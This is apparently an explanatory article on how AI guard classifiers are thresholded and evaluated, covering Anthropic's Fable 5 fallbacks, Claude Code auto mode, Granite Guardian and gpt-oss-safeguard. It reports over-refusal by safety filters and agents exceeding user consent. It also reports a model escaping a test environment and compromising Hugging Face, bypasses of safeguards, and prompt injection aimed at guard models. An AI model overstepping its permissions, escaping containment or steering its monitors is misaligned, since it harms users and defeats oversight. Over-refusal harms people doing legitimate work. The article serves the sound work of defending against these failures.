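Visibility could itself push the threshold in that direction, because the operator may want a wider margin around the content it most needs to stop when attackers can see which requests trigger the safeguard. This is an inference, since Anthropic did not spell out this reasoning in its statement.

Even so, a hidden safeguard makes thresholds harder to set. Users who get a degraded answer can't tell whether the safeguard was wrongly triggered or the model is weak, so they can't report the false positive. Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow its safeguards, and hiding the flags would have removed much of that evidence.

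With the fallback, a user also loses less from each false positive, because a harmless request sent to Opus 4.8 loses only the difference between the two models' answers. If that difference is worth a fifth of an answer, and the older model gives no dangerous help, the cost rule lowers the threshold from about 0.03 to about 0.007. Anthropic can therefore flag more requests for the same total loss to users, but the fallback does little for people whose work requires the stronger model.

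Anthropic's early figure was that fewer than 5% of sessions on average triggered a fallback, according to Tech Jack Solutions. This figure includes correct flags and counts sessions instead of requests, so it is not a false-positive rate. If every session had 20 requests and each request had the same chance of a flag, a 5% rate per session would mean about 0.26% per request. The average also hides large differences between users, since a virologist might trigger the safeguard far more often than a novelist would.

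An independent test from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, was better designed to find such differences. It gave Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from a range of academic subjects and reported the share blocked in each, with Opus 4.8 as a control. The control helps to distinguish blocks by Fable 5's classifier from refusals that are common to Claude models. The results came with a warning that they could become outdated, because Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model.

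### A deliberate safety margin

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it because of a reported way to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. When the controls were lifted, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained how the company chooses where its classifiers block. Anthropic deliberately sets them to flag some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

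A companion document from Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
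| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse engineering malware | Allow |

The categories define the risk, and the margin works like a threshold. Widening the margin catches more disguised harm in the top two rows but also blocks more requests in the bottom two. The false-positive rate depends on whether the third row counts as harmless. If only benign requests do, the rate leaves out blocks on low-risk work, even though people doing that work still encounter them. An operator that deliberately sets a margin should report the share of requests blocked in each category.

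Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 with a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how large the increase is. In its own tests, several less capable models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found through the bypass, so by the company's account, the extra false positives came with little direct reduction in harm. The classifier's main benefit may have been to reassure the government and restore access to the model.

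### Rewriting the biology rules

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that a broad classifier would let everyone else use the model weeks or months sooner. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a correction made by changing the risk definition. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe in detail which harmless uses were exempt, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier.

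In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly stay with Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, and Anthropic does not consider Fable 5 ready for professional biology research.

The size of the drop limits how precise the old classifier could have been. If the new one still catches everything harmful or dual-use that the old one caught, and the test traffic was the same, then at most 15% of the old fallbacks concerned such content, and the rest were false positives under the new rules. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish recall for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether the change also let a few more dangerous requests through.

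A higher threshold might have produced the same drop, but only new rules let Anthropic choose which kinds of question to release.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Requests about biology or language-model development fall back to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even when the user's question is harmless.

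The guide gives no numerical false-positive rates for any of the three models, but the billing rules show how the classifiers compare. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, reasoning-extraction and model-development classifiers refuse before any output. It explains that false-positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity, where it tells users to expect high fallback rates. Charging makes each false positive worse for the user, so it makes sense only where false positives are rare.

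### What security staff and researchers objected to

Security professionals' routine work includes much of what the classifiers are meant to stop. Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, called the resulting friction a "safety penalty". One example in *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) is a model that won't unscramble malicious code for an analyst trying to understand it. Anthropic categorizes reverse engineering malware as benign, so blocking that request would be a clear false positive. A refusal to explain a working exploit is harder to classify, because the same explanation could help an attacker.

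The article's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, but it refused, and the staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco does not name the model that refused, so the incident is not evidence about Claude. It does show that a false refusal can do much more harm than briefly annoying a user. A threshold that weighs false refusals against missed harms for the average user will be wrong for someone responding to a break-in.

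Bianco also argues that attackers use models with fewer restrictions, so the guardrails slow down only the defenders. This depends on what the blocked model can do that others cannot. If a freely available model gives the same help, missing a harmful request does little extra damage, because the attacker would have got the help anyway, and the threshold should be higher. Anthropic accepts this for ordinary software flaws, which it wants Fable 5 to be able to find. It aims to block only searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find. The disagreement is therefore partly about what other models can do, which changes each time a stronger open model appears.

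Safety researchers had a different complaint, about the category's boundaries. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on an AI safety forum, acknowledged that Anthropic's target was narrower than AI research in general. But it called the border between frontier model development and the rest of AI research, including much safety work, "extremely blurry", and pointed to a history of false positives in Anthropic's earlier classifiers. A better threshold won't help if people can't agree where the border lies. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison welcomed the end of the hidden safeguard but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

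Anthropic kept the category and later extended similar classifiers to Opus 5.5. It had defended the restriction to Fortune as a way to avoid helping the actors most willing to break its terms. It now says the classifiers target a narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design, so most machine-learning work should be unaffected.

### Verified access

For dual-use work, the text of a request often doesn't show whether it is harmful. A penetration tester under contract and a criminal may type the same words, and the guard model must give the same text the same score, so neither a new threshold nor a new risk definition can separate them.

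Information about the user can change whether a system should block a request. Suppose that one in 100 penetration-testing requests from the general public has criminal intent, and that a particular request has a calibrated score of 0.5. If only one in 10,000 such requests from verified professionals has criminal intent, Elkan's correction for a change in prevalence lowers the probability of criminal intent to about 0.01 when a verified professional sends the same text. With a threshold of 0.03, the system would block the request from a member of the public and allow it from the professional.

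Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes two programmes that work on this principle. Security staff with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Organisations that do life-science research can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research. The company also uses "account trust signals" to reduce false positives for everybody else.

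These programmes resolve only part of the complaint. The cyber programme gives organisations that already used Opus 4.8 through it access to Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but it doesn't cover Opus 5.5. Anthropic offers the programme to Fable users as a way to get more from the Opus model they fall back to. An analyst who discovers the restriction during an attack will have no time to apply. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and keep an alternative ready.

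### Two-stage classification in Claude Code

An AI agent can do damage even when the user means no harm, for example by deleting the wrong files. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, therefore asks for approval before it runs commands or edits files. Users approve 93% of these requests, and after enough of them people stop reading closely. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which classifiers make most of the decisions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for each stage of classification.

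An action goes through up to three steps:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project's own folder. These never reach the classifier.
2. A first stage reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, and answers yes or no to blocking in a single token. Its instructions tell it to "err on the side of blocking".
3. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reads the same input but reasons before deciding. The system blocks the action only if this stage agrees.

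Anthropic sets each stage's strictness through the wording of the prompt's last instruction, not through a numerical threshold. Everything before that instruction is identical in both stages, so the second stage can reuse almost all of the first's computation. Most actions pass the first stage and skip the second stage's reasoning.

The last column of the table follows from the published rates.

| Test set | Error | First stage | Both stages | Second stage's result on what the first flagged |
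|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | Blocks 4.7% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% | Releases 11% of dangerous actions |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | Releases 4% of dangerous actions |

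The rates of the two stages multiply. Of all harmless actions, the first stage flags 8.5%, and the second upholds 4.7% of those flags, which gives a final false positive rate of 0.4% (0.085 × 0.047). Of the dangerous actions in the second test set, the first stage catches 93.4%, and the second upholds 88.9% of those flags, which gives a recall of 83%. The second stage can only clear flags, so it lowers both the false positive rate and recall. The first stage must be the more sensitive one because the second never reviews the actions it passes.

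The multiplication works only if the second stage's rate is measured on the items that reach it. An operator who tests each stage separately on all traffic and multiplies the results will usually underestimate the combined false-positive rate, because the two stages tend to flag the same harmless actions, especially when both are given the same prompt.

The recall of the whole system also depends on the fixed rules. If a rule automatically allowed 5% of dangerous actions, overall recall would be 0.95 × 0.83, or 79%.

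Layers combine differently when each can stop an attack on its own. Their false alarms add up, but their miss rates multiply if their mistakes are unrelated. Auto mode also has a separate check for instructions planted in web pages or files, which adds a warning before the agent reads the text. In a hypothetical case, this check misses 20% of attacks, the agent heeds every warning, and the classifier misses 17% of the dangerous actions that follow. With unrelated mistakes, 3.4% of attacks succeed. Anthropic has tried to keep the mistakes unrelated by hiding the contents of files and web pages from the classifier.

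In 100,000 actions of which 100 are dangerous, the first stage alone would catch 93 of the dangerous actions and block about 8,490 harmless ones. Both stages together would catch 83 and block about 400. Adding the second stage would therefore avoid roughly 780 false blocks for each additional dangerous action it lets through.

Reasoning may not be why fewer harmless actions were blocked, since a higher threshold on the first stage's probability of "yes" could also have reduced that number. Anthropic doesn't report this comparison. It would be useful because reasoning lowered recall at strict false-positive limits in experiments by Chegini and colleagues.

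The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it rests on 52 examples. Nine misses in 52 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. Real examples are scarce because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice. The synthetic set is almost 20 times larger and its miss rate is a third as high, so an operator who tested only on synthetic cases would have underestimated the miss rate on real ones.

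In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but every version made the results worse overall. Users can adjust other parts of the definition by listing the systems they trust, adding or removing block rules, and writing exceptions. By default, the classifier treats only the user's current code repository as trusted.

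A false positive in auto mode causes little disruption because a block doesn't end the session. Claude receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the job. The system stops to ask the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block, so more than half of such sessions would fail if each block ended the session. At the first stage's rate of 8.5%, the same session would average 17 false blocks, close to the limit of 20.

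Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on most of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that it leads to fewer harmful actions than asking the user each time. This finding is based on sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety pipeline had flagged and a model then graded for severity of harm. The sample leaves out any harm the pipeline missed, and people who choose auto mode may give Claude different work from people who don't. The result is still plausible, because users rarely turn a request down. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

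## Granite Guardian: a risk definition in the prompt and a threshold on the answer

Granite Guardian, IBM's family of open guard models, takes its risk definition from the prompt. An operator can therefore change the definition between calls, whereas Anthropic has to retrain its Constitutional Classifiers to change what they look for. The operator can also read the probability of each Granite Guardian answer and set a threshold on it.

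### One call, step by step

Suppose an online pharmacy wants to stop people from using its chatbot to buy opioids. A check with Granite Guardian 4.1, released in April 2026, takes five steps. IBM Research's model card, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, provides the template.

1. The pharmacy's software sends the guard model the conversation, ending with the message to check.
2. It adds a final message, which opens with an instruction either to reason first or to answer at once.
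3. Under the heading "Criteria", that message gives the risk definition.
4. It ends with a fixed rule: answer "yes" if the text meets the criteria and "no" otherwise.
5. The guard model prints its answer, and the software compares the probability of "yes" with the pharmacy's threshold.

The definition can be one of IBM's or the pharmacy's own. The pharmacy might enter this:

> The user message tries to obtain prescription opioids without a valid prescription, including through slang or a false story. Questions about doses, side effects or overdoses do not count.

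The definition should name the user message, because the fixed rule refers to the assistant's last text even when the software is checking a prompt. An IBM Research example begins "User message contains personal information". *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) suggests using the definition slot to pass a whole policy to the model without fine-tuning.

IBM's built-in definitions cover general harm, social bias, jailbreaking, violence, profanity and unethical behaviour, along with factual faults such as claims that the source documents don't support. An operator should read the definitions rather than choose them by name alone. "Violence" includes content that merely depicts physical harm, so it could flag a war novel. "Profanity" typically leaves out slurs against particular groups, so a service that checks only for profanity may let them through. "Harm" covers text harmful "across all contexts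 and audiences". Read literally, that excludes a request for opioids, because the request is legitimate from a patient with a prescription.

The sample code on the 4.1 card reads only the printed word, not its probability, so an operator who copies it gets a fixed threshold of 0.5. An older card, IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B*, includes code for the probability. In its first example, a user asks what to hide in a friend's apartment to make it stink, and the assistant gives a list. This response scores 0.995 under the general harm definition. An operator who doesn't mind pranks would have to set the threshold above 0.995 to allow it and would probably miss serious harms, so a definition that exempts pranks is the better choice.

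The older code needs a change to work with version 4.1. It adds up the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at every token the model prints except the last. Version 3.1 prints a single word, so the sum is correct. Version 4.1 prints other tokens before the answer, and in reasoning mode it may print hundreds of words, so every likely "no" in the reasoning would count towards the score. The code should read the probabilities only at the position of the answer.

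The code also uses only the 20 most likely tokens. If "no" is not among them, the code gives it a probability of practically zero, so all such items tie at a score of 1. Padhi and colleagues mention that the calculation can cover the model's whole vocabulary, which would break most of these ties.

### Making "yes" mean a violation

The question in the 2024 template was whether the message was harmful according to the definition, so "yes" always meant a problem. In version 4.1, the question is only whether the text meets the criteria, so the meaning of "yes" depends on how the operator words them. In the 4.1 card's examples, "yes" means a problem for a criterion about personal information, but a pass for one requiring every line of a poem to start with a capital letter.

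A guard that blocks on "yes" needs a definition that describes the violation. If the pharmacy entered "The response does not reveal a customer's address", the guard would block safe answers and allow those that reveal an address. In its documentation for *GraniteGuardian*, a software wrapper around version 4.1, Mozilla.ai tells users to phrase criteria as violations because the wrapper treats "no" as safe.

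It is easy to write a definition in reverse, so that it describes acceptable text instead of the violation. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*, a guide to running the model locally, has an example headed "Custom Harm" whose criterion is that all lines must start with a capital letter. The poem in the example breaks this rule, so the correct answer is "no", and a guard that blocks on "yes" would let it through. Testing a new definition on a few obvious violations and a few harmless messages will reveal a reversal, because the harmless messages will score higher.

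### The 2024 models

IBM made the first Granite Guardian models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, by fine-tuning its Granite 3.0 language models. Padhi and colleagues paired 7,000 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset with responses from three language models, and three people labelled each pair. They then ran an early version of the guard on further examples and sent annotators 1,000 of those it classified with the least confidence. They also added synthetic examples of disguised attacks and of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to smash a ball in tennis.

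Each training example included the definition of its risk in the template, and there were only ten built-in risks. Padhi and colleagues designed the template to accept new definitions, but applying them depends on the model generalising from those ten. This is a good reason for their warning that custom definitions "require testing", which IBM still gives for version 4.1.

The 2024 tests pooled ten sets of prompts and responses and used the general harm definition. The table gives recall at the default threshold of 0.5 and at three limits on the false-positive rate. The false-positive rates in brackets are for the default threshold and are approximate, calculated from the published precision and the sizes of the test sets.

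| Guard model | Recall at the default threshold | At a 10% false-positive rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 74.7% (32%) | 50.4% | 18.5% | 2.1% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 73.5% (14%) | 67.6% | 29.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 60.7% (7%) | 64.8% | 32.0% | 3.3% |

At the default threshold, the 2B model seemed to catch slightly more harm than the 8B model, but only because it flagged about a third of the harmless items. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the 8B model led the 2B model by 17 points. The 8B model led Llama Guard 3 by 13 points at the default threshold, but by only 3 points at a 10% false-positive rate. It had the highest AUC of the nine models tested, 0.871 against Llama Guard 3's 0.826, but an operator who capped the false-positive rate at 1% would have caught more harm with Llama Guard 3.

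Some of these false positives are probably disagreements about what counts as harm. Each test set has its own rules for labelling items unsafe, while the guard applied one definition to all of them.

Padhi and colleagues also tested the narrower jailbreak definition on the jailbreak prompts in ToxicChat and reported a recall of 100%. IBM's card for version 3.1 gives 84% for the same test. Neither source reports how many harmless prompts the definition flagged, so it is unclear which version was better. Given this difference, an operator who upgrades should measure recall again, even if the definition stays the same.

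### Version 4.1 and balanced accuracy

Version 4.1 mainly improves support for custom criteria. IBM Research reports that, without reasoning, balanced accuracy on a test with several constraints per instruction rose from 0.458 in version 3.3 to 0.844 in version 4.1.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the positive cases that the model gets right and the negative cases that it gets right. For a guard model, this is

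balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

A model that always answers "yes" has a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 100%, so it scores 0.5 on this measure. Random guessing also scores 0.5 on average. Unlike F1, the measure does not depend on prevalence.

The table shows balanced accuracy for custom criteria, except in the last row, which shows F1 for general safety. The "prompted" column is for the ordinary Granite 4.1 8B language model, which was given the same task but had no guard training.

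| Test | 3.3, no reasoning | 3.3, reasoning | Granite 4.1, prompted | Guardian 4.1, no reasoning | Guardian 4.1, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, several constraints | 0.458 | 0.404 | 0.569 | 0.844 | 0.827 |
| InfoBench, labels by GPT-4 | 0.585 | 0.358 | 0.656 | 0.726 | 0.705 |
| InfoBench, labels by people | 0.535 | 0.366 | 0.602 | 0.706 | 0.688 |
| Safety test sets (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | – | 0.79 | 0.78 |

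Version 3.3 scored below chance on the first test, and with reasoning it did so on all three. A model that could not apply the criteria should score about 0.5, so a lower score suggests that it often gave the opposite of the right answer. One possible reason is that version 3.3 was trained to answer "yes" when there is a risk, whereas in these tests "yes" means that a requirement is met. A reasoning trace in IBM's documentation for version 3.3 ends with "Since there is a risk associated, the score is yes". Badly formatted answers could also have lowered the score if IBM counted them as errors.

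If reversed answers explain the balanced accuracy of 0.358, part of the improvement came from using "yes" correctly rather than from better judgement. Reversing every answer would raise that score to 0.642, and version 4.1's gain with reasoning on the GPT-4 labels would then be 6 points instead of 35. The comparison with the prompted language model partly avoids this problem. In that comparison, the gain without reasoning is 27.5 points on IFEval but only 7 to 10 on InfoBench.

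Even with a balanced accuracy of 0.844, an operator can't tell how many harmful requests a guard misses or how many harmless ones it refuses. A guard with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1.2% gets that score, as does one with a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 30.2%. In the earlier invented service with 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the first guard would miss 300 harmful requests and refuse 1,188 harmless ones, while the second would miss 10 and refuse 29,898.

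### What these tests show about a custom safety risk

The IFEval constraints include wrapping a response in quotation marks or ending it with a particular word. InfoBench breaks an instruction into questions, such as whether a text is a list of places and whether the places are in the United States. Good results show that the model can apply a new criterion to a text, as a guard with custom definitions must. But these criteria can nearly always be checked from the text alone. Whether someone is trying to buy opioids under a false story depends on intent, which people who want to get past the guard will hide.

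*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to DynaBench, another benchmark of custom rules. It argues that rules such as "Never use emojis" are closer to general instruction following than to safety policy. The objection applies even more to IFEval. Version 4.1's results are consistent with it, since the model's balanced accuracy is about 12 to 14 points lower on InfoBench, where more of the criteria concern meaning, than on IFEval.

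Results on the custom criteria improved, but F1 on the general safety test sets fell by two points without reasoning and one point with it. Those tests use the built-in harm definition, so they don't measure how well the model applies a custom one. Still, they provide no evidence that following format rules better makes a guard better at recognising harm.

IBM Research reports no error rates for a custom safety risk. Its personal information criterion has one worked example, in which a user offers a Social Security number and the model correctly answers "yes". IBM's documentation also includes version 3.3's reasoning for this example, which describes the message as unambiguous. But the number has 11 digits, and a real Social Security number has nine, so the answer would be a false positive for an operator who wants to catch only genuine identifiers.

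Results for other guards suggest that a guard that applies one kind of custom rule well may not apply another kind as well. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) tested DynaGuard 8B, a guard model trained to apply rules that the user supplies. It correctly classified 80.1% of DynaBench's conversations but only 64.1% of a new set of agent records with their own policies. Its recall was similar on both, at 69% and 73%, but its false-positive rate, calculated from the published figures, rose from about 9% to about 45%. An operator who relied on the DynaBench result would therefore have greatly underestimated false refusals on the agent records.

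A guard model's definition of harm can also differ greatly from a platform's own rules. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guards on content labelled according to such rules. For the social network X, the average false-positive rate was 22.1% for Granite Guardian 5B and 52.7% for the 3B model, compared with 8.0% for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail. To measure how much a custom definition helps, an operator would have to score the same items with and without it.

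A useful test set for the pharmacy would include disguised attempts to buy opioids and harmless questions that resemble them, such as a patient's question about how to renew a prescription. The results should list recall and the false-positive rate separately.

### Why a new definition needs a new threshold

Because the definition is part of the prompt, rewording it can shift every item's score, even if the meaning stays the same, and leave the old threshold too high or too low.

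In an invented example, the pharmacy starts with a broad definition, "The user message concerns the misuse of medicines", and a threshold of 0.60. It gets complaints about false refusals, so it switches to the opioid definition above. The second column gives the correct label under the new definition.

| Request | Harmful? | Score, broad definition | Score, narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to buy oxycodone without a prescription | Yes | 0.97 | 0.93 |
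| Asks which sellers skip the prescription check | Yes | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Asks in slang for "the strong ones, no paperwork" | Yes | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Asks which symptoms to invent to get codeine | Yes | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Nurse asks for the lethal dose of morphine | No | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Parent asks what to do after a child swallows codeine | No | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Customer asks about a cheaper brand of ibuprofen | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |

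With the broad definition, a threshold of 0.60 catches all four harmful requests but also blocks the nurse's and the parent's requests. With the narrow definition and the same threshold, Granite Guardian allows the nurse's and the parent's requests but misses two harmful ones, the slang request and the one with invented symptoms. These two match the narrower text less closely, so their scores fall below 0.60.

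The new definition is still better than the old one, because every harmful request now scores above every harmless one. Any threshold above 0.12 and up to 0.35 would separate the two groups. An operator who looked only at complaints would see the complaints stop and might never notice the missed harms. If the operator did notice them but left the threshold alone, they might wrongly blame the new definition and go back to the old one.

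To reset the threshold, the pharmacy has to score its calibration set again with the new definition and correct the labels. If the new definition is strictly narrower, only the items labelled harmful need checking, because nothing that was harmless can have become harmful. If it is broader, the harmless items need checking instead. A narrower definition also leaves fewer harmful examples. If only 60 of 300 remain harmful, that is too few for a conformal limit of 1% on missed harms, which needs at least 99.

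An operator who uses the cost rule keeps the same cut-off on the calibrated probability, because the costs haven't changed. The conversion from the model's scores to probabilities does have to change. IBM Research describes version 4.1's judgements as "calibrated" but reports no calibration error, so the operator will have to measure it for each definition.

When several definitions run side by side, each may need its own threshold. A threshold of 0.60 may suit "violence" but be far too high for the opioid definition. False positives also add up across definitions, so five definitions with a 1% false-positive rate each could block up to 5% of harmless requests.

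### What reasoning does to the probability

In reasoning mode, version 4.1 writes an explanation before its answer. If the explanation ends with a score of "yes", the answer token that follows will almost certainly be "yes" too. That token's probability then mostly reflects whether the answer agrees with the explanation, and is a poor guide to how likely the item is to be harmful.

This fits the loss of recall that Chegini and colleagues found when Llama 3 8B reasoned before answering. They didn't test Granite Guardian, but the mechanism should be the same. On HarmBench responses, their reasoning model caught 89.0% of the harmful items at the default threshold but also flagged 44.1% of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold to cut false positives to 5% reduced recall to 0.4%, and the operator had few options between these two extremes.

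For version 4.1, reasoning also does not improve accuracy on most of IBM's tests. It lowers results by about two points on custom criteria and one point on general safety. It helps only in checking whether answers are faithful to their source documents, where balanced accuracy rises from 0.760 to 0.764. An operator who wants an adjustable threshold should therefore run the model without reasoning.

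An operator who needs reasoning could get a rough score by running the model several times with some randomness and using the share of "yes" answers. Ten runs give only 11 possible scores and take ten times the compute, so the method makes sense only for a few doubtful items. IBM's *Granite Guardian Library* also includes an add-on that checks a scenario against a policy and can return "Ambiguous" when it can't classify the scenario with enough certainty. Those cases could go to a human reviewer.

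Reasoning is more useful after a message is flagged, when a reviewer wants to know why. The pharmacy could score every message without reasoning, then run the reasoning mode only on the flagged ones. The reviewer should still check the message itself, since IBM Research warns that the explanations "may not be faithful".

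## gpt-oss-safeguard: a written policy and a reasoned verdict

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models released in October 2025, reads a whole policy, reasons about how the policy applies to an item, and gives a verdict. Granite Guardian, by contrast, takes a short definition, returns a probability, and mostly does better without reasoning. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator gets an explanation for each decision but no useful score, and so controls the verdicts almost entirely through the wording of the policy.

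According to OpenAI's model card, the larger model has 117 billion parameters, with 5.1 billion active at a time, and fits on one high-end GPU. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters, with 3.6 billion active.

### From policy to verdict

The operator's software sends the policy in the system message and the prompt, answer or conversation to judge in the user message. The model writes its reasoning in one channel and its verdict in another. The operator chooses the form of the verdict, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes three forms: a single digit (1 for a violation, 0 for none), a label that also names the broken rule, or a longer record with a confidence word and a short rationale.

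OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under a fixed policy. It infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, without being given the policy text, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. gpt-oss-safeguard, like Granite Guardian, takes the written policy as input, so an edit applies from the next call. OpenAI first built an internal tool of this kind, Safety Reasoner, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for matching experts' judgements under a given policy.

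Reasoning probably helps a model follow the written policy. *LPG* (2026) tested what happened when the rule an item violated was deleted from the policy. A small general-purpose model then changed its verdict to "safe" 82% of the time with reasoning and 64% without.

The content can also contain instructions, such as an order to answer 0, which the guard may follow because it is a language model. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a related test, in which a user message is meant to make the model say "access granted" against the system message. The 120B model resisted 72.8% of the time and the 20B model 51.2%, both less often than the ordinary gpt-oss models they came from. The test covered chat rather than classification, but the results are a reason to try such attacks on the guard before relying on it.

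### Writing the policy

OpenAI recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't, and four to six short examples near the boundary. The online pharmacy from the Granite Guardian example might start with this:

> Instructions: Decide whether the customer's message violates this policy. Return exactly one character, 0 or 1.
>
> Definitions: An opioid is any medicine containing codeine, morphine, oxycodone or fentanyl, under any name, including slang.
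>
> Violates (1): The customer tries to obtain an opioid without a valid prescription.
>
> Does not violate (0): The customer asks about doses, side effects or overdoses.
>
> Return only 0 or 1.
>
> Examples: "Any oxy going? No paperwork." Answer: 1. "Can I take codeine with ibuprofen?" Answer: 0.

The policy doesn't define "valid prescription", which can cause both false refusals and missed harms. A patient writes, "My morphine prescription ran out yesterday. How do I get a new one?" The patient wants an opioid and has no valid prescription, so a literal reading gives 1, a false refusal. Another customer writes, "My neighbour sold me her oxycodone prescription. It's signed and in date. Can you fill it?" If "valid" means only genuine and current, the output is 0, a missed harm.

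Making the guard stricter or more lenient overall would not help, because the harmless message fits the words of the rule better than the harmful one does. The pharmacy has to rewrite three lines:

> Definitions: A valid prescription is one that a licensed prescriber wrote for the person who will take the medicine, and that has not expired or been used up.
>
> Violates (1): The customer asks the pharmacy to supply an opioid without a valid prescription, or asks how to get a prescription by deception.
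>
> Does not violate (0): The customer asks how to get or renew a prescription through a doctor.

Both messages should then go into the examples. The model's reasoning can help an operator find such gaps, since it may show how the model interpreted "valid". But it isn't a reliable record, and OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy.

To leave less to interpretation, the guide also advises operators to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and provide for manual review of ambiguous cases. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) explains that platforms likewise write policies for front-line human moderators as black-and-white codes so that different people reach the same decision. Even experienced teams find it hard to write rules this precise. OpenAI's *Helping developers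 build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) attributes both gaps in protection and overly broad filtering to imprecise rules, and supplies ready-made policies on six risks, including dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods.

The examples should include implied harm. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, gave guard models instructions for a kitchen robot in which an ordinary task had a harmful purpose, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. When the text only implied the purpose, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged at most 6% of the instructions, though human annotators recognised the harm in 82%. Adding examples of implied harm to the policy may narrow such a gap, but the pharmacy would have to test that.

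OpenAI reports that the model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but that early testing suggests 400 to 600 work best. It gives no figures for this. Several policies can share one prompt, but this causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy", so OpenAI suggests compressing each to 300 to 600 tokens. It also advises against capping the length of the output, because the model needs room to reason. A cap that cuts off the verdict can cause false refusals. For example, Mozilla.ai's wrapper for the model treats an item as a violation whenever it can't find a verdict in the output.

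### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI ran three tests. The first used internal data, with several policies in the prompt at once, and counted an item as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels under every policy. The other two used public datasets, ToxicChat and the moderation set OpenAI released with a 2022 paper.

| Model | Several policies, all correct | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
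|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
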